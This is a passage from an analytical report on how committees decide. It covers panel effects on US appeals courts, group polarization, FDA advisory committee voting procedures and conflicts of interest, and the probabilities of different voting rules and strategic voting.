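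The federal appeals courts allow a better comparison because they assign cases to panels of three judges more or less at random. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 4,958 published decisions on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They used the appointing president's party as a rough guide to each judge's politics. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, assembled about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020, most of them routine. In about 550,000 of these, one side seemed weaker, such as a prisoner or an immigrant in a dispute with the government.

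| Judges on the panel | Liberal rulings on contested subjects (Sunstein and colleagues) | Rulings that favoured the weaker side (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39 per cent | 16 per cent |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61 per cent | 20 per cent |

Two votes decide a case, so two judges from the same party can outvote the third. Yet in the areas where the parties differed, panels of three Democratic appointees ruled liberally 11 percentage points more often than panels with only two. Judges' individual votes in these areas also varied with their colleagues' party. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 63 per cent of the time when they sat with two other Democratic appointees, and 45 per cent when they sat with two Republican ones. Republican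 appointees did so 44 per cent of the time with two Democratic colleagues and 30 per cent with two Republican ones. Outnumbered judges from the two parties therefore cast liberal votes at nearly the same rate.

Sunstein and colleagues think group polarization partly explains why panels differ. Three judges who lean the same way will think of few arguments for the other side, and each becomes more confident when the others agree. Lawyers argue both sides before every panel, so their arguments cannot explain the difference.

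The pattern did not hold in every area of law. In criminal appeals, disputes over the taking of private property and challenges to the reach of federal power, the two parties' appointees voted much alike. On abortion and capital punishment they voted differently, but their colleagues had almost no effect on their votes. Judges' convictions on those two subjects may be too firm for a colleague to change.

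These figures also lack the baseline that the mock-jury study had, because nobody recorded the judges' views before they conferred. Three Democratic appointees may push one another further than any of them would go alone. Or each may do what they would have done alone, while a lone Republican appointee restrains two Democratic ones. Either effect would produce the 11-point gap, but only the first is polarization.

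### The influence of a lone dissenter

Cross and Tiller's *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998) proposed a version of the second account, in which an outnumbered judge on a three-judge panel can act as a whistleblower. If the other two want to depart from precedent, the third can threaten to write a dissent that draws a higher court's attention to the departure. The majority may then back down to avoid a reversal. No judge has to change their opinion about the case, so this is bargaining rather than persuasion, but it is still a deliberation effect because the exchange changes what the majority is willing to sign.

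Cross and Tiller studied rulings on federal agencies by the appeals court in Washington, DC. Under a Supreme Court doctrine that applied until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. According to Sunstein and colleagues, panels of three Republican appointees upheld the agency's reading only 33 per cent of the time when they might be expected to oppose the agency. The rate was 62 per cent when one of the three judges was a Democratic appointee.

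Polarization could explain that difference, but it does not easily explain the results for Democratic majorities that might be expected to support the agency. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld the agency 71 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for panels of two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee. If like-minded judges become more extreme together, the all-Democratic panels should have upheld it more often. In both comparisons, the panel with one member from the other party came closer to the deference the doctrine required, as the whistleblower theory predicts. But this evidence comes from one court and one doctrine.

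Kastellec's *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* tests the theory in another way. If a lone judge's influence depends on the courts above, it should be greater when those courts are likely to take that judge's side. The Supreme Court was conservative in the years studied, so a lone Republican appointee should have had more influence than a lone Democratic one, and the votes showed this pattern. The effect was largest where the full appeals court, which can rehear a panel's case, also had a Republican majority. Ordinary group polarization gives no reason to expect this pattern. The pattern also fits the table, in which replacing one judge makes more difference on an all-Democratic panel than on an all-Republican one.

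Scholars still dispute the whistleblowing theory. Pauline Kim found that lone judges had influence when the full appeals court was on their side, but not when only the Supreme Court was. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, replied that Kim was wrong to reject the theory. Researchers also cannot neatly separate bargaining from persuasion. As Kastellec acknowledges, a judge who cites a Supreme Court precedent may simply convince the other two that it applies. But to the extent that lone dissenters rely on the threat of review, they would have less influence on a committee whose decisions nobody reviews.

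About 97 per cent of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous. Among these, panels with more Democratic appointees favoured the weaker side more often. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that a different set of members would have reached the same decision. Cohen's result also counts against the argument of two former chief judges that unanimity shows law, not politics, settles most cases.

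The effect of having three members from one side may have grown. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2025) used more than 400,000 cases to examine how often panels overturned trial judges. In published decisions since 2000, panels reversed about 37 per cent of rulings. Panels with one Democratic appointee were 2.4 percentage points more likely than panels of three Republican appointees to reverse a trial judge nominated by a Republican president. With two Democratic appointees the difference was 6.5 points, and with three it was about 13, so the third added about as much as the first two together. The pattern was similar in cases with no obvious ideological content, and it appeared even among judges appointed before 2000. Cohen and Dehejia infer that judges partly favour their own side, whatever their legal philosophy.

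### Betting on ice and managing funds

Each year, people in Alaska bet on the minute when the ice on the Tanana River will break up, and those who guess correctly share a jackpot. Some bet alone and others form pools. In *Moderation in Groups* (2010), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira compared the two and found that pools were less likely to bet on unusually early or late dates. They concluded that the members' differing opinions tend to cancel out.

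Michaela Bär, Alexander Kempf and Stefan Ruenzi reached a similar conclusion about American mutual funds in *Is a Team Different from the Sum of Its Parts?* (2011). Funds run by teams followed less extreme investment styles than funds run by one manager, and spread their money more evenly across industries. They were also less likely to end the year with very good or very bad results. But fund companies choose which funds to give to teams, and may keep the most extreme strategies for star managers. The Alaskan study has a similar weakness, since people with unusual theories about river ice may prefer to bet alone.

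These studies conflict less directly with the evidence of amplification than they seem to. The mock-jury and Colorado researchers compared each group with its own members, while Adams and Ferreira, like Bär and colleagues, compared groups with other people who acted alone. A group can therefore polarize relative to its own members and still look moderate next to people who acted alone.

Suppose that individual guesses about the ice have a standard deviation of six days, which means that they typically fall about that far from the average guess. If people with unrelated opinions form pools of five, and each pool bets on the average of its members' guesses, the bets have a standard deviation of 6/√5, or 2.7 days. The pools look moderate, although none has shifted from its members' average. If discussion then moves every pool's bet 50% farther from the overall average guess, the standard deviation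 rises to 4.0 days, so pools still make less extreme bets than individuals even though every pool has polarized.

The result changes if the members of each pool think alike. With a correlation of 0.8 between their guesses, the standard deviation of the pools' averages is 6 × √((1 + 4 × 0.8)/5), or 5.5 days. The same discussion effect raises it to 8.2 days, so the pools are now more extreme than individuals, whose standard deviation is 6 days.

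Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from how the groups were formed. The Colorado researchers picked people for their shared politics, whereas workmates who bet together have no particular reason to share a view of river ice.

### Briefing papers and moderators

Information and procedure matter too. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which Sunstein (2005) describes as asking people for their judgments only after they have discussed public issues together. Organisers usually invite a random sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing papers, provide trained moderators and let the groups question experts who disagree with one another. Participants answer a confidential questionnaire and do not have to reach a joint decision.

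In 2022 Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn published an analysis of 21 such polls. Across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, they found no routine or strong polarization. If anything, the groups moved slightly toward the middle. Fishkin has an interest in the method's success, but the analysis covers far more groups than most experiments on polarization.

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado experiment in both membership and procedure, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä held procedure constant in a Finnish experiment published in 2015. They assigned people to discuss immigration in like-minded or mixed groups and gave both the same briefing material, rules and trained moderators. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and their members who had opposed immigration became more favourable to it. Good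 procedure can apparently prevent polarization among people who agree, at least when the briefing contains arguments they have not already considered.

A committee may receive balanced papers and still not benefit from them. If the staff who prepared a proposal also write the briefing, committee members could all read the same one-sided arguments and then confirm one another's impressions.

### Grant reviewers and company directors

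Scientists who review grant applications resemble an expert committee more than jurors or members of the public do. In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and formed four panels, which scored the same applications before and after discussion. Members of each panel agreed more after talking, but the panels agreed less with one another. If discussion had moved all four panels towards the right score, it should also have brought their scores closer together. Reviewers could easily have mistaken the growing agreement within their own panel for greater accuracy.

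*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, tested how expert reviewers respond to one another in two competitions for real research funding. The 369 reviewers scored projects and then saw scores that the researchers attributed to other reviewers. They lowered their own scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. They also looked harder for weaknesses when they saw low scores.

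This asymmetry would make a group more cautious even if its members were evenly split. Suppose one reviewer gives a project 4 out of 10 and another gives it 8. If the first moves up by half a point and the second moves down by one and a half, the average falls from 6 to 5.5. Similarly, Jagau and Offerman's participants gave way more readily to a cautious majority when they could determine the whole group's pay. A research funder would be likely to reject some good proposals, since unusual proposals tend to attract at least one harsh score. However, the evaluators did not meet, so a persuasive advocate could not argue for a project.

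Some of the best evidence of amplification on company boards comes from acquisitions. A company that buys another usually pays a premium over the target's market price. In a 2013 study, David Zhu estimated which way directors leaned from the premiums they had approved on other boards. Boards whose directors were used to high premiums tended to pay even higher ones, and those used to low premiums tended to pay even lower ones. Chance alone would normally make the next premium less extreme than the directors' past average, so the result is hard to dismiss as a statistical accident. But past premiums are only an indirect measure of what directors privately thought of the deal, and Zhu could not observe the meetings.

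Other research on companies points toward moderation. Shijun Cheng reported in 2008 that firms with larger boards had less variable results, which Cheng attributed to larger boards needing more compromises to reach agreement. But firms in steadier businesses may choose larger boards. Like the ice and mutual fund studies, Cheng's study compares different organisations, so it does not rule out polarization within a board.

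### Feedback, repetition and compromise

Many committees make the same kind of decision repeatedly and see how it turns out. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan studied such decisions in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). Princeton students set interest rates in a simulated economy, alone and in groups of five, and tried to keep inflation and unemployment near their targets. They also had to notice and react to a shock to the economy. Groups scored somewhat better than individuals and reacted no more slowly. It made little difference whether groups decided by majority or unanimously.

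Blinder and Morgan measured skill and speed, not how extreme the decisions were, so their result is only indirect evidence of moderation. But it suggests that feedback might keep some committees from going to extremes. Students who had raised rates too far saw unemployment climb and could reverse course. A jury that awards too much never finds out, partly because nobody can say what the correct award would have been. Fund managers get frequent feedback, while a board may wait years to learn whether it overpaid for an acquisition. None of these studies varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so its effect remains a plausible guess.

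Having a middle option can also help. A pool can choose a date between its members' favourites, and a fund can buy half as many shares as its boldest manager wants. An appeals panel has to uphold a ruling or overturn it, at least in part, although its judges can compromise on how broadly they word the opinion. But a middle option is not enough by itself. The mock juries could have settled on any sum, and they often chose one near or above the highest figure any member had favoured.

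Working together for years can have the opposite effect from feedback. Appeals judges often share a court for decades, and Sunstein and colleagues mention an informal understanding that judges dissent from each other's opinions only over serious disagreements. Writing a dissent also takes time and rarely changes the outcome. A judge who expects to sit with the same people again therefore has a reason to save objections for the cases that matter most, and the majority faces less resistance in the rest.

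## FDA advisory committees and the approval of risky drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refers some of its hardest cases to committees of outside experts, who question the evidence in public and then vote. The agency publishes full transcripts, so researchers can study these committees far more closely than company boards or juries.

### Who sits, who asks and who decides

The FDA has used advisory committees systematically since 1972. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, explain that the agency wanted help from specialists and a way to hear outside views, such as those of consumer groups. It also wanted the public to accept its decisions more readily, so it has some interest in its committees agreeing with it.

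Each committee usually covers one field of medicine and has 11 members who serve for four years, including a consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. The FDA adds temporary members who know the disease or the drug. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members filled half the seats at 88 meetings. Because the agency chooses them meeting by meeting, its choices could produce a selection effect. Temporary members were more favourable to the drug in 12 of the 18 meetings where they and the permanent members took opposite sides, but a split of that size could easily be due to chance.

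The FDA and the company each prepare briefing papers, and the FDA writes the questions for the committee, usually two to six. Typical questions are whether the drug is safe, whether it works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. At the meeting, both sides present their evidence and take questions from the committee, and members of the public who registered in advance can speak. The committee then discusses each question in public, and its members vote yes, no or abstain. The majority's answer becomes the committee's recommendation, which the FDA does not have to follow.

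Nobody records members' views before a meeting, so the transcripts cannot show whether discussion makes a committee more willing to accept risk than its members were individually. Researchers have instead compared the committees with the FDA and studied what changed when members stopped hearing one another's votes before casting their own.

### Is the agency bolder than its advisers?

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 of them, with 149 votes in favour, 66 against and four ties. By November 2022 the FDA had followed 262 of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with its actions (88 per cent). The agency seems more willing to accept risk than its advisers,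 since it had approved 142 of 147 new drugs after a favourable vote but also 20 of 60 after an unfavourable one.

An earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues, reported by Brennan (2019) in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, suggested the opposite. It compared 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 83 cases (22 per cent), and in 62 of those it was stricter than the committee.

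Much of the conflict comes from how long the researchers waited before checking what the FDA had done. Zhang's team checked one year after the vote. Daval's team checked at one year and again in November 2022, and its two checks gave opposite results for new drugs.

| | Not approved after a favourable vote | Approved after an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
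| By November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 of 30 disagreements (73 per cent), close to the 75 per cent in Zhang's data. By November 2022, it was more lenient in 20 of 25. The FDA took a median of 700 days to approve a drug after an unfavourable vote, compared with 74 days after a favourable one. A company may produce new evidence in that time, so many of the late approvals did not overrule the committee on the evidence it had seen.

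*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports that Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, concluded from the final figures that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". The one-year figures don't support this, since by then the agency had acted in line with 85 per cent of favourable votes and 88 per cent of unfavourable ones.

An advisory committee has to vote on the day of its meeting, while the FDA can ask the company for more data. If waiting has few drawbacks, it can make sense for the agency to postpone approving a drug that it would approve if it had to decide immediately. Its early strictness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it demands a higher chance of success.

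The pattern was different for drugs already on the market. Zhang's team looked at 27 votes on safety measures, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The FDA went against the committee's advice 13 times, and in 12 of those cases it did not take a step the committee wanted. Zhang told BioWorld (2019) that the agency tended not to start new actions of any kind, perhaps to protect its credibility. Such a preference for the status quo would make the FDA look cautious about approving new drugs even as it accepted more risk from existing ones.

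High agreement does not show that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that members may have predicted what the agency would do anyway, or the agency may have organised the meeting to favour the decision it wanted.

### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they voted. At the 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chair called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since the summer of 2007, members have all voted at the same time, at first usually by raising hands and later by pressing a button. They then state their votes for the record and explain them.

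In its guidance on the change, the FDA cited the risk of "momentum", in which later voters follow earlier ones. It also worried that a member's comments during the vote could change how others interpreted the question. But it rejected secret ballots because it wanted each opinion linked to the expert who held it. Urfalino and Costa add that the FDA was under attack at the time for its slow response to the dangers of Vioxx, which Merck had withdrawn in 2004. Critics suspected that conformity on the committees helped drug companies.

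Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used 10,466 votes to estimate how often committee members followed earlier voters against their own judgment, which economists call *herding*. Votes were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. The drugs might have differed between the periods when the two procedures were used, so the researchers built a model of how members vote. In the model, each member forms a private reading of the evidence and votes yes if the chance that yes is correct exceeds a personal threshold. The average threshold was 58 per cent overall, 67 per cent for consumer representatives and 49 per cent for patient representatives.

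A simplified example shows how herding works. Suppose each member's private reading is right 80 per cent of the time, which is close to the estimate, and every member needs to think the drug is at least 58 per cent likely to deserve approval before voting yes. If that likelihood is 80 per cent before anyone adds a private reading, a member with an unfavourable reading lowers it to 50 per cent and would vote no. But if the member has just heard a colleague vote yes, the likelihood returns to 80 per cent, and the member should vote yes.

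If the drug is initially as likely to be bad as good, a single no vote is enough to change the vote of a member with a favourable reading, lowering that member's estimate that the drug is good from 80 per cent to 50. It takes two yes votes to change the vote of a member with an unfavourable reading. Herding can therefore push a committee toward risk or toward caution, depending partly on how the case looked at the start.

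Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account and that about 9 per cent of votes cast in turn were herd votes, or roughly one vote per question on a committee of 11. Temporary members were more susceptible to herding than permanent ones. After allowing for differences in the members and the questions, members were about six percentage points more likely to vote yes when they voted in turn. This fits the critics' suspicion that conformity favoured approval, though other changes between the two periods could also explain the difference.

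Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou think the rule change affected the discussion more than the vote. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they compared the transcripts of 563 drug and device meetings from 1999 to 2016. They mapped the words spoken at each meeting so that words with similar meanings lay close together, then measured how much of the map the discussion covered. After the change, discussions ranged more widely, members directed more of their questions to one another, and they shared speaking time more equally. The wider discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes.

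Chan and Markou argue that a member who expects to hear the others vote can wait to learn from their votes, while one who must vote at the same time has to get that information from them beforehand. If so, simultaneous voting helped with unshared facts as well as with herding. But a wider vocabulary is only indirect evidence of this, because a committee can cover more topics without anyone revealing a fact that the others lacked.

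They also checked what happened to the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs the committee recommended | 78 of 116 (67 per cent) | 155 of 215 (72 per cent) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (9 per cent) | 5 of 145 (3 per cent) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (33 per cent) | 6 of 68 (9 per cent) |

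The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs, yet fewer of the approved drugs ran into trouble, so greater caution alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Part of the improvement arises because the dangers of a drug approved in 2000 have had longer to emerge than those of one approved in 2015. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals did not. In *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, published by Emory's Goizueta Business School, Chan calls decisions made by simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective", which is a strong claim to base on 11 withdrawals.

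All the committees changed their procedure at once, so no group kept the old rule for comparison, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. Researchers also cannot tell from the data whether false rejections became more or less common, because drugs that a committee opposes seldom reach the market soon enough for anyone to learn whether the committee was right.

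In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modelled meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimate that cutting the time for deliberation would generally make recommendations much less accurate. They put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80 per cent for seven of 15 committees but below 50 per cent for four. Each of those four was very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, but poor at the other. Canen and Iaryczower attribute this almost entirely to how members weighed false approvals against false rejections, not to poor information. But their model assumes that members learn only from what everyone hears, while Newham and Midjord's model depends on members having private information. If members do hold back what they know, some of what looks like a difference in preferences may be a difference in information.

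Voting in public may also affect how much risk members accept. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers members who care about both the committee's decision and having voted the right way themselves. On a large committee, one vote rarely changes the result, so members may care more about their own record. If people blame members for backing a dangerous drug but not for opposing a useful one, voting no is safer for them. Yet the human drug committees backed 68 per cent of new drugs, so fear of blame does not dominate their votes.

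### Members with ties to drug companies

In February 2005 an FDA panel of 32 considered whether two Pfizer painkillers, Celebrex and Bextra, should stay on the market and whether Merck's Vioxx could return. Narrow majorities favoured keeping Bextra and allowing Vioxx to return. According to Urfalino and Costa, an investigation for *The New York Times* then found that ten of the members had financial ties to drug companies, mostly to Pfizer. Those ten votes could have decided the outcome. A tie to Pfizer is an obvious reason to favour Bextra, but not a competitor's drug. Members might have supported both drugs out of general goodwill toward the industry or because they sincerely believed patients needed them.

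The FDA had long granted waivers to members with financial conflicts of interest because it believed the best experts often worked with industry. Later research gives this belief some support. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak link between financial conflicts, as the FDA narrowly defines them, and votes for approval. When conflicts were defined more broadly, members who had them were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Ties to competitors might explain part of this result, since a member with such ties could gain from a rejection. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their financial conflicts did.

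Excluding conflicted members also has drawbacks. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of the research, describes a sharp fall in average expertise after an act of Congress effectively shut these members out. Chan and Markou found that discussions ranged more widely when members had larger conflicts.

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced limits on company employees serving as committee members. Industry representatives had no vote, so removing them could change only what the other members heard.

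### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

Two approvals became famous because the FDA went against its advisers. One was for eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. In April 2016 a committee of 13 voted on full approval, with three members in favour, seven against and three abstaining. The committee also voted on accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. BioWorld reported five votes in favour and eight against, but one member said afterwards that he had meant to vote yes. That would have made the result six to seven, and one more changed vote would have produced a recommendation to approve. The FDA approved the drug in September, after a public outcry and an internal dispute.

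The committee was much clearer about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and voted almost unanimously against it in 2020. The FDA gave it accelerated approval anyway in June 2021. Three advisers resigned, and one called it the worst approval decision they could remember. Many doctors would not prescribe the drug, and its manufacturer had withdrawn it by the start of 2024.

The evidence that aducanumab slowed mental decline was already weak when the committee met, and the same weakness later put doctors off the drug, so the committee was not merely lucky. However, the drug's commercial failure does not prove that the committee was right and the agency wrong.

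The FDA may also have disagreed with its advisers about how much risk to accept. Patients with Duchenne or Alzheimer's had few or no other treatments, so refusing approval could also harm them. This lowers how likely a drug must be to work to justify approving it. Newham and Midjord's estimate that patient representatives have a low threshold for approval fits this reasoning. A yes-or-no vote does not show whether a member doubted the evidence or thought the stakes required stronger evidence.

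### Fewer meetings, and a revival in 2026

The number of FDA advisory committee meetings on human drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The share of approved new drugs that had first gone to a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The agency still followed most of the advice it received, but it asked for much less. Daval and colleagues suggest that the cost of preparing for meetings and a greater reliance on internal reviews may explain the decline. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* offers a harsher interpretation, that the FDA avoids reconvening its advisers before a controversial reversal in order to escape outside scrutiny.

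Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted only seven FDA advisory committee meetings in 2025, and the agency went against three of the votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved Zusduri and Blenrep after unfavourable votes and rejected SI-6603 after a favourable one. The rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 was 16 per cent. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the increase is weak evidence that the agency had changed its attitude to advice.

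Better evidence came from what officials said and did. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said of committee meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." He later appeared to soften this view, and he resigned in November, but Jefferies found no new meetings after August. The FDA also held two "expert panels" that year, one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy, and critics called them one-sided.

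By the summer of 2026, panels were voting on individual products again. In June, one unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first refused to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). Two days earlier, agency scientists had pointed out shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). In July, a panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, although Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, found little substantive evidence behind them. A week later, another panel supported Replimune's melanoma drug. The FDA had rejected the drug twice, and agency scientists were still worried about the evidence, according to Gardner (2026) in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*.

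All three panels voted for wider access, two of them after criticism from the agency's own scientists. Three cases are too few to show that the panels have become bolder, but they show that the FDA had not abandoned outside votes on individual products, despite what Tidmarsh had suggested.

### What other committees could copy

The most useful practice for other bodies that approve risky products, including committees at AI companies, may be recording by name who objected and why. When an FDA committee considered the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, some members warned that a two-year trial was too short. Serious complications did appear much later, often after about ten years. Anyone can see from the transcript that the problem was foreseeable and who foresaw it. Members who do not work for the company or the agency also have less reason to withhold such a warning.

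The FDA seldom explains in detail why it has approved a drug that its advisers opposed. It did publish a point-by-point response to their objections to aducanumab, and Daval and colleagues suggested that response as a model for future cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making*, which draws on interviews with 30 current and former committee members, also calls for a clear process for explaining such disagreements.

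Explanations would not give the committees control over their agenda, because the FDA decides whether to call a meeting, which temporary members to invite and what to ask. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised it without consulting the committee again. The agency also asked advisers whether approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib should wait for trial results. They said yes, but the agency approved both drugs before the results arrived.

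The FDA can also ask a committee for a discussion without a vote. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes", according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. Discussion conveys doubts that a yes-or-no vote leaves out, but without a vote it is harder to tell when the agency has gone against its advisers. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a mandatory vote whenever a committee reviews a medical product.

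Comparing votes with what later happened to each drug would help to show which committees are too bold or too cautious, but Chan and Markou had to search drug databases, journals and news reports by hand to find those outcomes. Even with a complete record, the votes would be hard to score, because a member who was 60 per cent sure that a drug's benefits outweighed its risks and one who was 99 per cent sure are both recorded as voting yes. If members wrote down their probabilities before the discussion and again when they voted, researchers could check their accuracy on approved drugs and measure, for the first time on these committees, how far the discussion had changed their estimates.

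## Voting rules, vetoes and unanimity

An FDA advisory committee recommends a drug when more members vote yes than no. Other bodies require a larger majority or a unanimous vote, and some let one person approve or block a proposal alone. In the five-member committee with thresholds from 50 to 90 per cent, everyone read the evidence the same way, so the rule only determined whose threshold counted. When members can misread the evidence, the rule also affects how often their mistakes lead the committee to the wrong decision.

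### How many votes to require

Suppose each of n members votes yes with probability p, regardless of how the others vote, and approval takes at least k votes. The chance of approval is the sum of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

over every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

In a hypothetical committee of seven, each member wrongly votes for a dangerous product with probability 0.3 and wrongly votes against a safe one with probability 0.2. Under majority rule, a dangerous product passes if at least four members make a mistake. The chance of that is 35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³ + 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷, or 12.6 per cent. The table compares this with other rules. In the last two columns, all seven members rely on the same evidence half the time, and then they are either all correct or all wrong.

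| Yes votes needed | False approvals | False rejections | False approvals, evidence shared half the time | False rejections, evidence shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.001% | 61% | 10% |
| 4 (majority) | 12.6% | 3.3% | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 42% | 15% | 31% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 0.02% | 79% | 15% | 50% |

If members vote independently, requiring unanimity almost eliminates false approvals, but the committee rejects four in five safe products. If half of all products are dangerous, requiring seven votes instead of six is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false rejection. Requiring five votes instead of four is worthwhile if a false approval does more than 1.2 times as much harm.

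Shared evidence removes most of the protection that a stricter voting rule provides. If all seven members trust a misleading test report, they will approve a dangerous product under any rule, so the false approval rate cannot fall below 15 per cent however many votes the committee requires.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If 21 such members were each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority would approve only 2.6 per cent of dangerous products. But if all 21 relied on the same evidence half the time, and so voted alike, they would approve 16 per cent, which is more than seven independent members would approve.

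A chain of approvals, such as the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz studied, works like unanimity, because a proposal must pass at every level. If a product has to pass three departments, each as fallible as the seven members, the chain approves 2.7 per cent of dangerous products and rejects 49 per cent of safe ones. That assumes each department checks the product as carefully as it would alone. If the last department trusts the first two and approves everything they pass, false approvals rise to 9 per cent.

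### Voting against one's own evidence

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that this arithmetic can mislead because members may have good reason not to vote as their own evidence suggests. They wrote about juries that must be unanimous to convict, but the argument also applies to committees that must be unanimous to approve.

Suppose half of all products are dangerous and the seven members consider false approvals and false rejections equally bad. One member has an unfavourable reading of the evidence. Under unanimity, this member's vote changes the outcome only if the other six all vote yes. If those six vote according to their readings, there are six favourable readings and one unfavourable one. The odds that the product is safe are then (0.8/0.3)⁶ × (0.2/0.7), or about 103 to 1, so the member should vote yes.

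If everyone with an unfavourable reading reasoned like this and always voted yes, every product would pass, and the others' votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing how they vote, members with unfavourable readings vote yes about 65 per cent of the time. The committee then approves 14 per cent of dangerous products and rejects 40 per cent of safe ones. Majority rule gives members no reason here to vote against their readings, and it produces fewer errors of both kinds, approving 12.6 per cent of dangerous products and rejecting 3.3 per cent of safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that adding members can make unanimity more dangerous. Here, the share of dangerous products approved under unanimity rises slightly, to 15 per cent, when the committee has 12 members.

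The result depends on how members weigh false approvals against false rejections. If they consider a false approval three times as bad as a false rejection, strategic voting under unanimity lets through 2.7 per cent of dangerous products. That is over 100 times the figure for members who vote as their evidence suggests, but far below 12.6 per cent.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

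These findings are compatible because a single member can block a unanimous verdict. If members of the seven-person committee with unfavourable readings voted yes 45 per cent of the time instead of 65, false approvals would fall from 14 per cent to 3. People can therefore vote strategically often without producing as many false approvals as the theory predicts. For groups that voted without talking first, Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake.

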